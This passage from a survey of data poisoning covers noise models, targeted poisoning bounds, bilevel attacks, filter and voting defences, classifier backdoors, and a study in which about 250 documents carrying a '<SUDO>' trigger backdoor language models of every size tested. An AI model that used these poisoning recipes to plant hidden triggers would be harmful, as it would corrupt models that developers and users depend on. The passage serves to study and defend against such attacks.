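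The nasty adversary can also remove clean examples of its choice, whereas the malicious adversary in effect only adds bad ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, examined how much this helps the adversary against algorithms that run in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, a brute-force search for the best-fitting rule keeps the error proportional to η under both kinds of noise, so any larger difference must come from limits on computation.

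If an algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, malicious noise and nasty noise are essentially equivalent. Blanc and colleagues show how to convert an efficient algorithm with error ε under malicious noise at rate η into an efficient algorithm with error 1.01 × (ε(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. At a noise rate of 5%, an error of 5.3% becomes about 10.1%, close to the 2η limit. The main idea is that removing examples has the same effect as changing the distribution of inputs, and the original algorithm already works for every distribution.

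That reasoning fails when the algorithm only has to work for one known distribution. For any factor, say 100, there is then a set of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/100. The proof assumes, as cryptographers generally do, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions).

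The construction hides a secret key in the training data. Some examples reveal the key bit by bit in an error-correcting code, and the labels of the rest look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can add an example that contradicts one of the key's bits. The learner then receives both versions, one of which must be forged, so it treats the bit as missing and recovers it using the code. A nasty adversary replaces the original example and leaves no contradiction. Because the code words contain few 1s, it can change every 1 to a 0 by corrupting only a small share of the examples, which erases the key.

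Blanc and colleagues acknowledge that this set of rules is artificial and leave open whether natural ones behave the same way. They also show that the gap shrinks to a factor of two for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, meaning that adding the same input once with each label does not change the result. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at 10%, it can be converted into one that withstands nasty noise at any rate below 5%.

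### Attacks on one chosen input

The limits described so far concern the error over all inputs. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) study an attacker who tries to cause an error on one target input, drawn at random from the same source as the training sample. The attacker sees both the sample and the target before changing up to a share η of the sample. They measure harm by the probability of an error, averaged over targets.

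Hanneke and co-authors proved in 2022 that if some candidate rule is perfect on clean data, the best achievable error is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. The factor d arises because the attacker can spend the whole budget on whichever target comes up. Suppose the attacker can corrupt η = 0.1% of the data, and ten rare groups, whose labels are unrelated to one another, each make up 0.2% of it. The budget is enough to relabel half of one group, which leaves its labels evenly split, so the learner can only guess. An indiscriminate attacker can spoil only one group, which affects 0.2% of inputs. A targeted attacker sees the target first and spoils the group it belongs to, so all ten groups, which account for 2% of targets, are at risk. The learner guesses wrong on about half of these, so its error is about 1%, which matches dη with d = 10.

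Often no candidate rule is perfect, for instance because patients with identical records have different outcomes. Chornomaz and colleagues then measure harm by the excess error, which is how much the learner's error exceeds the best candidate's. They prove that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and η = 0.1%, this is of order 10%, ten times the figure when a perfect rule exists.

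They explain the square root with a coin. The learner sees many tosses of a possibly biased coin and has to predict one more, but the attacker knows that final toss and can alter a share η of the others. A good learner must usually predict tails when the chance of heads is 40% and heads when it is 60%, so its chance of predicting heads rises by a large amount across those 20 percentage points. If η = 1%, the attacker can shift the apparent chance of heads by one point either way, a window of two points. In some two-point window, the learner's chance of predicting heads must rise by roughly a tenth of the full amount, and the attacker picks a coin with a bias in that window.

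Deterministic learners do much worse. For example, a learner might see 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predict whichever result was more common. Without poisoning, it would be wrong half the time, as any learner would. But the numbers of heads and tails are usually so close that an attacker who changes 100 tosses, or 1% of the data, can reverse the majority. The attacker can therefore make the prediction wrong about 98% of the time. Hanneke and co-authors proved that this kind of attack can push the error rate of any deterministic learner close to 100%.

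Randomness prevents this. For the coin, the learner can take a random subsample of about 1/η tosses, here 100, and predict its majority. On average only one of the 100 is poisoned, and reversing the majority typically takes around ten changes. For general sets of rules, Chornomaz and colleagues use a learner that picks a rule at random, strongly favoring rules that make fewer mistakes. They also prove that any such guarantee can hold against an attacker who sees the learner's random choices before acting, if the learner uses its random numbers in a suitable way. A learner designed this way does not need to keep those choices secret in this setting, but secrecy may still matter for other learners.

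More data does not remove the problem, because for every learning algorithm there is a fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

The phrase "of order" leaves out large constants. The proved lower limit on the excess error is √(dη)/36, and the upper limit is 36√(dη) times a logarithm. In the example with d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the lower limit is about 0.3% and the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. The upper limit falls below 100% only when dη is less than about four in a million. These results show how the harm grows with d and η, but not how large it is in a practical case.

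### Where random noise does nearly as much harm

A theorem in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2023) counts against the claim that the choice of examples is what matters. It concerns adversarial risk instead of ordinary accuracy. Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has a point within distance ρ that the model labels wrongly. Harm therefore requires an evasion attacker who alters inputs after training, regardless of who or what corrupted the labels.

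These proofs apply to models that fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks can do this and still score well on ordinary test data. Each wrong label the model memorises creates a point that it misclassifies, and an attacker can make any input within distance ρ fail by shifting it to that point. A poisoner can place these points where they put the most inputs at risk. Random noise scatters them, but with enough examples the scattered points put most of the same inputs at risk.

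The theorem compares a poisoner who inserts wrong labels at rate η into a set of m examples with uniform random noise at the same rate. If the poisoner can make a constant share of inputs vulnerable, the noise produces at least half as much adversarial risk, provided that the evasion attacker may move inputs twice as far and the noisy dataset is larger by a factor of order log m. The extra data are needed for the same reason that someone collecting random stickers has to buy many duplicates to complete the set. For 50,000 examples, log m is about 11, so the noise may involve roughly 11 times as many wrong labels, even though the rate is the same.

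This is consistent with Diochnos's results, which concern ordinary accuracy. When a learner chooses among a limited set of rules, the correct labels outweigh scattered wrong ones. Paleka and Sanyal's theorem is about models that reproduce every wrong label, so it doesn't cover training methods that avoid memorising them.

A related result guarantees that adversarial risk will be at least one quarter if the noisy training set is large enough, but the required size can be impractically large. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, it would be more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples with ρ = 0.2. Earlier experiments had found a strong effect with 50,000. They also prove that the guarantee cannot be much improved without further assumptions, because some models could memorise the noise and remain robust. They suspect, but do not prove, that neural networks have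 tendencies that make the effect stronger.

Uniform noise is also a poor substitute for human error here. Paleka and Sanyal trained image classifiers until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The wrong labels were either human mistakes or uniform noise at the same rate, about 9% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, and about 40% on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Uniform noise reduced robustness more on both datasets. With human mistakes on CIFAR-10, the model was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels.

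They attribute this to people's tendency to mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours, so a memorised mistake puts few other inputs at risk. They prove that a model can stay robust when errors are confined to many small, unusual groups, even if uniform noise at the same overall rate makes every such model vulnerable. Errors spread across common inputs are therefore more dangerous for robustness, while errors concentrated in a rare group are more dangerous for accuracy within that group. Whether random noise is mild depends on whether the developer cares about robustness or rare-group accuracy.

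### From theorems to a particular model

In an impossibility proof, the prover chooses the data as well as the attack. Kearns and Li's limit applies because the learner must cope with every distribution, including one with a rare input whose label can't be inferred from the other examples. A real dataset may contain no comparable rare input, or the model may be able to predict its label from similar inputs.

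For linear classifiers, the malicious noise rate a learner can tolerate can depend heavily on assumptions about the inputs. According to Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, Kearns and Li's early analysis makes no assumption about the data and tolerates a rate of order ε, the target error, divided by the number of input features. Awasthi and co-authors later gave an efficient algorithm that tolerates a rate of order ε if the clean inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution. With 100 features and a target error of 5%, these rates are 0.05% and 5%, ignoring constants. Shen proved that the same algorithm needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features and also works under a slightly relaxed form of nasty noise. A hospital would have to check whether its records are close enough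 to log-concave.

The reassuring theorems assume that a perfect rule is among the candidates and that the algorithm finds the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Neither is certain when someone trains a neural network. The theorems can also require far more examples than any real dataset contains. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, has up to 2^(32,000,000) possible settings. Even with almost no noise, the bound for random classification noise requires about 18 billion examples to guarantee an error below 5% for such a network. Networks of that size often perform well with far fewer, so the bound is a poor guide to how much noise they can tolerate.

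All these results also take the rate of corruption as given, but a developer may not be able to infer it from the data. In Kearns and Li's example, the better-fitting rule disagrees with 4.76% of the labels. A developer who assumed random noise would estimate its rate at 4.76% and conclude that about 22% more data would make up for it. They could discover the mistake by looking at u and v separately, since u has no conflicting labels and v has equal numbers of each label, but they still couldn't tell which label for v is correct. To get a figure for one model and one dataset, a developer has to compute a certificate for that model, or attack it and count the errors.

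## Experiments that compare random and chosen corruption

Testing a model against poisoning is harder than testing it against random label errors, which researchers can create by changing labels at random. For poisoning, they first have to find examples that do a lot of damage, and the damage shows only after training. Researchers usually treat this search as one optimisation problem nested inside another.

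### The attacker's optimisation problem

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who can add examples to a training set but cannot alter the ones already there. Let T be the clean training set, P the added examples, and V a separate set of clean examples that stands in for test data. Write L(D, w) for the loss of a model with parameters w on a dataset D, where loss is the smooth measure of error that training reduces. The attacker's problem is then:

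choose P to maximise L(V, w*), where w* is the w that minimises L(T ∪ P, w)

The inner minimisation is ordinary training on the combined data. The outer maximisation is the attacker's search for the examples that maximise the trained model's loss on clean data. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best response.

The difficulty is that P affects L(V, w*) only through the parameters that training produces. By the chain rule, the effect of a small change in P is a product:

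effect of P on the loss = (effect of w* on the loss) × (effect of P on w*)

The first factor is easy to compute. The second depends on how the outcome of training would shift if a poisoned example moved slightly. For a very simple model, this shift can be calculated exactly. If the model is the average of 100 blood pressure readings and the attacker supplies one of them, raising that reading by one unit raises the average by 0.01. For a neural network, the formula involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, so the matrix for a network with a million parameters would have a trillion entries. Lu and colleagues avoid writing out the matrix by using an algorithm that needs only its products with vectors. Their attack alternates between one update to the poison and 20 training steps for the model.

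Maximising the model's loss on the poisoned training set itself takes less computation, but an added example that is hard to fit raises that loss without making the model worse on clean data. When Lu and colleagues tried this type of attack on a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 percentage points.

These methods start from some initial poison and improve it step by step, so they can stop well short of the best attack. The damage they cause is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, and a failed attack may only mean that the search missed a stronger one.

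### One crafted image among a hundred

An early experiment of this kind attacked support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. The boundary depends on relatively few training examples, and an exact formula describes how it moves when one of them changes slightly. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used that formula to craft poisoned images.

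"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012) describes experiments on linear classifiers trained to tell apart two handwritten digits (7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0), with 100 training images and 500 validation images. The attack began with a copy of an image of one digit, labelled as the other. An algorithm then repeatedly changed the copy's pixels in the direction that most increased the validation loss, and retrained the classifier after each change. In the runs presented, the finished image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the mislabelled copy, so they measure the error after a single random label flip.

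Both versions add one example, so the difference comes entirely from that example's content. The random flip changed only a label, while the attack could also set 784 pixel values. The experiment therefore combines the advantage of choosing which examples to corrupt with that of rewriting inputs, which the proofs treat separately.

The small training set also favoured the attacker, because one image was about 1% of the data. Biggio and colleagues note that results varied a lot between runs, and that an attacker would not normally know the training data. Lu and colleagues later applied this attack and another to training sets of different sizes, keeping the poison at 3% of each. Both attacks became less effective as the sets grew.

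### How much random mislabelling models can absorb

Rolnick and colleagues (2017) tested the opposite extreme, a huge amount of untargeted corruption, in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every original training image and added a set number of noisy examples for each one. With ten noisy labels for every clean label, a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, still reached 85% accuracy.

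Counting the labels helps explain this result. Suppose there are ten classes, and each clean label comes with ten noisy ones spread evenly over the classes. The correct class then has two labels and each of the other nine has one, so the correct class is still the most common even though wrong labels outnumber right ones by nine to two. An attacker who could choose the ten noisy labels would assign them all to the same wrong class, which would then outnumber the correct class by ten to one.

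The experiment's design also favored the network. It added examples with noisy labels but left the correctly labeled ones unchanged, and a noisy label could depend on the correct class but not on the particular image. Rolnick and colleagues contrast their finding with the brittleness of networks under adversarial noise, but the work they cite is about altered inputs to trained models. They did not compare random labels with labels chosen by an attacker.

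Simpler models can be more sensitive to random label noise. The "label flipping attack" in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* picks the examples and their wrong labels uniformly at random, so it is label noise in the terms used here. With 8,000 training images of handwritten digits and 20% of the labels wrong, two linear models, logistic regression and a support vector machine, lost 7.1 and 5.0 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost 0.8. On images of clothing, the three models lost 5.0, 6.0 and 0.2 points, respectively.

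Scattered errors tend to cancel when many trees vote, which may explain the forest's stability. Forests in the same study were still vulnerable to poisoning. When they classified images containing a trigger, the backdoors succeeded at least 99% of the time.

### Random and chosen flips at the same budget

A cleaner comparison changes the same number of labels in both cases and leaves the inputs unchanged. Horváth and colleagues did this on the ten-class CIFAR-10 images. They flipped the labels of randomly selected images in one condition, and of the images with the largest gradients in a separately trained network in the other. An example's gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change that would reduce its loss fastest, so these images had the strongest influence on that network's training.

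They then trained a standard image network in two ways. Ordinary training draws every example equally often. Gradient-norm sampling, which is meant to make training more efficient, draws examples with larger gradients more often and gives each of those draws less weight to compensate. The table gives the average accuracy on clean test images over three runs.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary training, random flips | Ordinary training, chosen flips | Gradient-norm sampling, random flips | Gradient-norm sampling, chosen flips |
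|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 10% | 87.8% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 10.0% |
| 25% | 77.7% | 74.9% | 86.0% | 10.0% |

Under ordinary training, choosing which labels to flip, rather than flipping them at random, made a difference of only 1.2 points at a 10% budget and 2.8 points at 25%. Under gradient-norm sampling, the model was useful when the flips were random but did no better than chance when they were chosen. With 25% of the labels flipped by choice, 83% of the draws went to mislabelled images. A developer who tested both procedures only with random errors would have concluded that gradient-norm sampling was safer.

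Picking the images with the largest gradients is only a rule of thumb, so the small gap under ordinary training doesn't measure the worst case. The rule can even do less harm than random flips. Horváth and colleagues also trained a network on a random quarter of CIFAR-100 with 10% of the labels flipped. Its accuracy was 54.8% with random flips and 58.8% with chosen ones. This may be because images with large gradients are often unusual, so a wrong label on one of them causes fewer errors on other images. An attacker who solved the two-level problem would not choose flips that do less harm than random ones.

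Extra random flips appear to help very little when an attacker is targeting one particular input. For each test record, Gupta and colleagues searched for a small set of label flips that would allow the desired answer. Across 15 datasets, the average size of these sets ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels, although two flips were enough to allow a model to classify one handwritten 0 as a 4. On census data with about 80,000 training records, the average was 2,542 flips, or 3%.

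They then trained new classifiers with half of these flips, all of them, and two and four times as many, where the extra flips were random. Adding random flips to the full chosen set sharply reduced overall accuracy without making the desired answer more likely. On the census data, the full set produced the desired answer only about a third of the time, since training doesn't necessarily produce the classifier that the attacker wants.

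### Why attacks on whole networks achieve little for their budget

The strongest evidence that indiscriminate poisoning is not a serious threat comes from researchers who were trying to make it work. Lu and colleagues ran several attacks on full-size image datasets, adding poison equal to 3% of the training set, which was 1,260 images for the MNIST digits and 1,050 for CIFAR-10. For comparison, they also added images relabelled by a fixed rule. This only roughly approximates random noise, because every image of a given digit gets the same wrong label. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

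| Data and model | Clean accuracy | Relabelled images | Best other attack tested | New attack by Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 69.44% | 0.45 | 1.13 | 4.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 0.16 | 2.05 | 5.54 |

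The crafted images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by about 35 times as much as relabelling did. For logistic regression the ratio was less than two, because relabelling alone already reduced accuracy a fair amount.

In absolute terms, though, a drop of 5.5 points is small, given that the attacker knew the training data, the network's design and the training procedure, and that the computation took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. Accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, which any routine test on clean data would reveal. *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (Lu, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that the damage grows only modestly as the attacker adds more poison.

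Part of the explanation is probably that the clean examples are all still in the training data. A linear classifier has a single straight boundary, so it can fit bad examples only by moving that boundary and getting some good ones wrong. A large network can fit both. In Horváth and colleagues' experiment with 10% chosen flips, the ordinary network reproduced 97% of the wrong labels and still classified 86.6% of clean test images correctly. Lu's thesis describes neural networks as significantly more robust to these attacks than linear models. However, size does not reliably protect a network, since ResNet-18 lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the smaller convolutional network did.

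Some harmful outcomes also cannot be produced with only a few poisoned examples, whatever those examples contain. Training settles at parameters where the pushes from all the examples cancel out. Suppose that, at the parameters the attacker wants, the clean examples push the model away with an average strength of 0.2, and no poisoned example can push back with a strength above 2. The attacker then needs at least one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), by the same three researchers, derives an easily computed threshold of this kind for the share of poison needed to reach a given set of parameters. Their experiments confirmed that this share is critical to an attack's success.

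The attacks may also be far from optimal. On the MNIST convolutional network, an older method that crafts poisoned images one at a time ran for 2,153 hours and reduced accuracy by 0.09 points. The new attack reduced it by 1.11 points in 75 hours. That is about 12 times the damage, so the earlier result mostly reflected the limits of the older algorithm. The 2023 paper improved on existing attacks again and says there is room for more effective ones.

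The experiments therefore support a limited version of the claim about worst-case tampering. At the same budget, optimised poison does much more damage to a deep network than simple relabelling does. But no attack in these studies destroyed a well-trained network's overall accuracy with a few percent of poison, except when the training procedure had a specific weakness, as gradient-norm sampling did.

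### Remedies that rely on averages

Many methods for handling label noise assume that wrong labels are a minority in every part of the data, but an attacker can violate this assumption by mislabeling most of the examples in one group.

In the hospital example from the beginning, the attacker flipped 16 of the 30 labels in a rare group. One standard remedy gives each record the majority label among its most similar neighbours. This repairs nearly every mistake when the errors are random and scattered. After the attack, however, a correctly labelled record in the rare group has 13 correct and 16 wrong labels among the other 29 records, so the remedy changes its label to the wrong one. A wrongly labelled record has 14 correct and 15 wrong labels among the others, so its label stays wrong, and all 30 labels end up wrong.

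Another remedy corrects for the noise arithmetically. A developer who knows the noise rate η can turn around the earlier formula for a rule's disagreement with noisy labels:

estimated true error = (disagreement − η) / (1 − 2η)

At η = 1.6%, the formula converts the correct rule's 1.6% disagreement with the labels into an estimated error of zero. The reversed rule, which is wrong about every rare patient, disagrees with 1.4% of the labels and gets an impossible estimate of −0.2%. The reversed rule still ranks first because the formula applies the same correction to every rule and so cannot change their order.

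A remedy for label noise may still help against some attackers. Horváth and colleagues use three of their small proxy models to rank the examples by loss. A mislabelled image tends to rank among the hardest in all three, whereas the rank of an informative borderline image varies, so their method concentrates on images whose rank varies. With 25% of the labels flipped, it raised accuracy from 77.7% to 87.0% for random flips and from 74.9% to 84.5% for chosen flips. It also did well when they chose the flips by another rule.

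This is good evidence about the rules they tried, but not a guarantee. Their theorem about separating corrupted from clean examples would need at least several hundred proxies for a dataset of this size. It also assumes most corrupted examples are hard for nearly all the proxies, and an attacker can try to choose examples that aren't.

### Filters and the data that set them

Sanitisation filters are meant to remove poisoned examples from the training data. A simple filter discards any example too far from the average of its class. How well it works depends on which data are used to calculate that average.

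Suppose 100 genuine blood pressure readings average 120, and a filter discards any reading more than 40 units from the average. If the developer knows the genuine average, the filter removes everything above 160. If the filter instead computes the average from the file, an attacker can add 30 false readings of 172. These raise the file's average to 132, so they are exactly 40 units away and the filter keeps them all. The filter also now discards any genuine reading below 92.

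Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated approximate upper bounds on the damage that any attack could do to a model trained on filtered data. The bounds assume that the training and test data are similar, and that the filter does not change the clean data much. For a filter that does not depend on the poisoned data, the upper bound on test error was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for a second dataset. The same calculation produced an attack that came close to the bound, so the bound was not much higher than the damage an attack could actually do.

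When the filter had to rely on possibly poisoned data, an attacker with a 30% budget raised the error on the digits to 40%. The certificate was correct for the filter it described, but a developer without clean reference data cannot build that filter.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) documents that attackers have defeated common data filters by adapting to them. A trusted set of examples would help, and a developer who could afford a large one could train on it alone, but the paper notes that trusted examples may be expensive or impossible to collect.

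### A guarantee from voting

A developer can limit the influence of poisoned data without trying to find it. In deep partition aggregation, a defence Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, the developer splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and takes a vote of the models' predictions for each new input.

Suppose there are 250 models, and for some input 180 vote "healthy" and 70 vote "ill". An attacker who inserts one example affects one part of the data, and therefore one model. The same is true of an attacker who removes one. At worst, the affected model switches from "healthy" to "ill". After k such changes, the vote is at least as favourable as:

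180 − k for "healthy" against 70 + k for "ill"

With k = 54, "healthy" still wins by 126 to 124, but with k = 55 the vote could be tied. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to survive up to 54 insertions or removals, whatever the examples contain and however much the attacker knows. The proof holds for any type of model and any data distribution.

The proof requires each example's content to determine which part it goes to, for instance through a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed number that looks random. If the developer assigned examples to parts in order, one insertion near the start could move every later example to a different part. Each model's random choices must also be fixed in advance, and the models must not share any component trained on the full dataset.

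If the hash depends only on the input, a record with a flipped label stays in the same part and affects only one model, so the guarantee covers 54 flips. Altering the input may move the record to another part and affect two models, so the guarantee covers only 27 such alterations.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, especially for rare groups. With 50,000 training images, each of the 250 models trains on only about 200. If a dataset contains 30 records from a rare group, at most 30 models will train on any of them, and at least 220 will train on none. The vote on a patient from that group may therefore be lopsided and wrong, in which case the certificate guarantees the stability of a wrong answer.

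The certificate also assumes that one bad example is enough to take over a model, which is often far too pessimistic. At a noise rate of 1%, a file of 50,000 labels contains about 500 errors, and most of the 250 parts receive at least one. The guarantee covers only 54 changes, so it gives no assurance here, even though two wrong labels among the 200 in each part might hardly affect the model trained on it. The certificate is useful against a few errors placed as harmfully as possible, while averages work well when there are many scattered errors.

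### What exact certification can handle

Partition voting requires the developer to train hundreds of models rather than one. Sosnin and colleagues instead analyse an ordinary training procedure without changing it. Their exact method expresses the attacker's changes, every training step and the final evaluation as a single optimisation problem, with a variable for each training example that indicates whether the attacker has altered it.

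A general-purpose solver then computes a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case harm. Any poisoned dataset it finds is a real attack, so the worst case is at least that bad. The solver also relaxes some of the constraints to compute a level of harm that no attack can exceed. When the two bounds are equal, the developer has the most harmful possible attack and an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate, but it may overstate the danger.

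The linear models were trained on sets of 80 to 320 examples. One training run on the smallest set had only 16 parameter updates. Each problem had a limit of one hour on eight processor threads.

On a synthetic dataset of 100 points in two classes, the solver proved an attack optimal within the hour only when the attacker could flip five labels or fewer. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Bounds let the solver skip most of these combinations, but the bounds become looser as the number of allowed flips grows.

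Within these limits, the exact method gives information on problems where faster approximate certificates could guarantee only an accuracy of at least 0%, which is always true. On a dataset about diabetes progression, it found the most disruptive way to alter up to 50 of the 320 training labels by a limited amount. With those changes, the training loss oscillated instead of settling.

Gupta and colleagues compute a range for the fewest label flips needed to attack one chosen test record, which lets them handle larger datasets than an exact calculation would. For the lower end of the range, they split the training data into small pieces and add up the fewest flips needed in each. A classifier that fits the whole altered dataset must also fit every piece, so this sum cannot exceed the true minimum. The calculation averaged less than four minutes per test record, even with 80,000 training records.

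The resulting ranges are wide. On the census data, the average lower limit was 87 flips and the average upper limit was 2,542, about 29 times as high. For more than half of the test records, the lower limit was zero. The lower limit applies only to classifiers that fit every altered label. Ordinary training often fails to fit some labels, so a real classifier might change its answer after fewer flips than that limit.

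## Experiments with targeted errors and hidden triggers

Indiscriminate attacks on large networks do little damage for the amount of data they poison, partly because the clean examples keep training the model towards the right answers. Clean data counteract backdoors and other targeted attacks much less, because these attacks change the model's behaviour only on inputs about which the clean data contain little or no evidence.

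### A group with no genuine members

In the hospital example, the attacker needed 16 wrong labels to outvote the genuine records in the rare group. Suppose the attacker instead adds a meaningless code to the notes of some ill patients and labels those records "healthy". No genuine record contains the code, so the attacker has created a group in which every label is wrong, however many genuine records the hospital collects.

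A linear model shows why the planted rule need not cost any accuracy. Let the model compute a score for each record:

score = w·x + b·t

Here x holds the ordinary measurements and w their weights. The number t is 1 if the record contains the code and 0 otherwise, and b is the weight learned for the code. Because t is 0 in every ordinary record, b can take any value without changing the predictions for those records.

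Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. A clean record has no effect on b, again because t is zero, whereas all the poisoned records push b in the same direction. (They also push on w, but there the clean records push back.) With k poisoned records, one pass through the data in batches of B records changes b by roughly:

change in b ≈ k × learning rate × average push per poisoned record / B

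This formula does not include the size of the dataset. Adding clean records lowers the fraction that is poisoned, but each poisoned record still changes b once per pass through the data. In a real network, ordinary inputs use many of the same parameters as the trigger, so the formula is only a first approximation.

A model does not learn such a rule from scattered random errors. If 50 genuine records happen to share an unusual phrase and 2% of all labels are wrong, about one of the 50 will be mislabeled, and the correct labels on the other 49 will counteract it. The chance that all 50 are mislabeled is about 10⁻⁸⁵.

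*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tests both random label noise and a backdoor on 5% of the training images of handwritten digits. Random wrong labels reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.05% to 87.65%. For the backdoor, Khan and Abusaqer added a small white square to the corner of the images and relabelled them as 0. The model's accuracy on clean images was 90.10%, but it classified 98.6% of nonzero digits as 0 when they had the square. The experiment used a single random seed, though chance could hardly explain a gap this large.

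The images that received the square were also chosen at random from the digits other than 0. The attacker's advantage therefore came from giving the poisoned images consistent content, not from choosing which images to poison. An adversary under malicious noise, who can rewrite only randomly selected examples, could plant the same backdoor.

### Early attacks on image classifiers

The poisoned images in BadNets, the 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues, had visibly wrong labels, so a person looking through the training set might notice them. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) used the feature collisions described earlier, and its altered images kept labels that a person would accept. Training on these images caused the finished model to misclassify one chosen test image.

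The attack needed only one altered image when the victim retrained just the last layer of an existing network. When the victim trained the whole network, the attack needed about 50 images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in. Training the whole network changes its internal representation, which can separate the altered images from the target again.

Correct labels are an obstacle for backdoors too. If a picture of a dog contains a trigger and is labeled "dog", the model can predict the label from the dog alone and ignore the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, note that Turner and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 by weakening the natural features of the poisoned images, so that the trigger became the more useful clue to the label.

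### Gibberish from 250 documents

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier poisoning experiments assumed an attacker who controlled a fixed share of this text, such as the 0.1% in Zhang and colleagues (2024). In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) instead tested a fixed number of poisoned documents. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

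They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a given amount of computing power, so the datasets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount, which made the smallest dataset 6 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

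Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. Many other behaviours, such as obeying harmful requests, can be measured only after further training.

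The researchers tested each model by having it continue 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely options. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, so this experiment has no percentage success rate.

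The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. In charts published by Anthropic, the final increase with 250 documents was roughly 400 to 500 for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models and about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four models.

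The charts also suggest why 100 documents were too few. The two largest models behaved normally until they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, then changed sharply. The smallest model changed after about 150 to 250. A run with 100 documents therefore ended just before the effect would have appeared. The required number varied somewhat, and the smallest model needed the most even though its data had the highest share of poison.

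### Why a percentage misleads

The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The poisoned share of the training data was:

- 420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035% for the smallest model
- 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016% for the largest model

A share of 0.0035% was enough for the smallest model. Assuming the same share for the largest would suggest that the attacker needs about 5,400 documents, which is 22 times too many. The last column of the table shows how many documents of this length a budget of 0.1% allows.

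| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

A percentage thus makes the attack look harder as models grow, when the attacker's task has barely changed.

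In this comparison, larger models were trained on larger datasets. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might happen to cancel out the effect of the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data avoid this problem by keeping model size fixed. Across this fourfold range of data, it took about the same number of poisoned documents to change the 600-million-parameter and 2-billion-parameter models.

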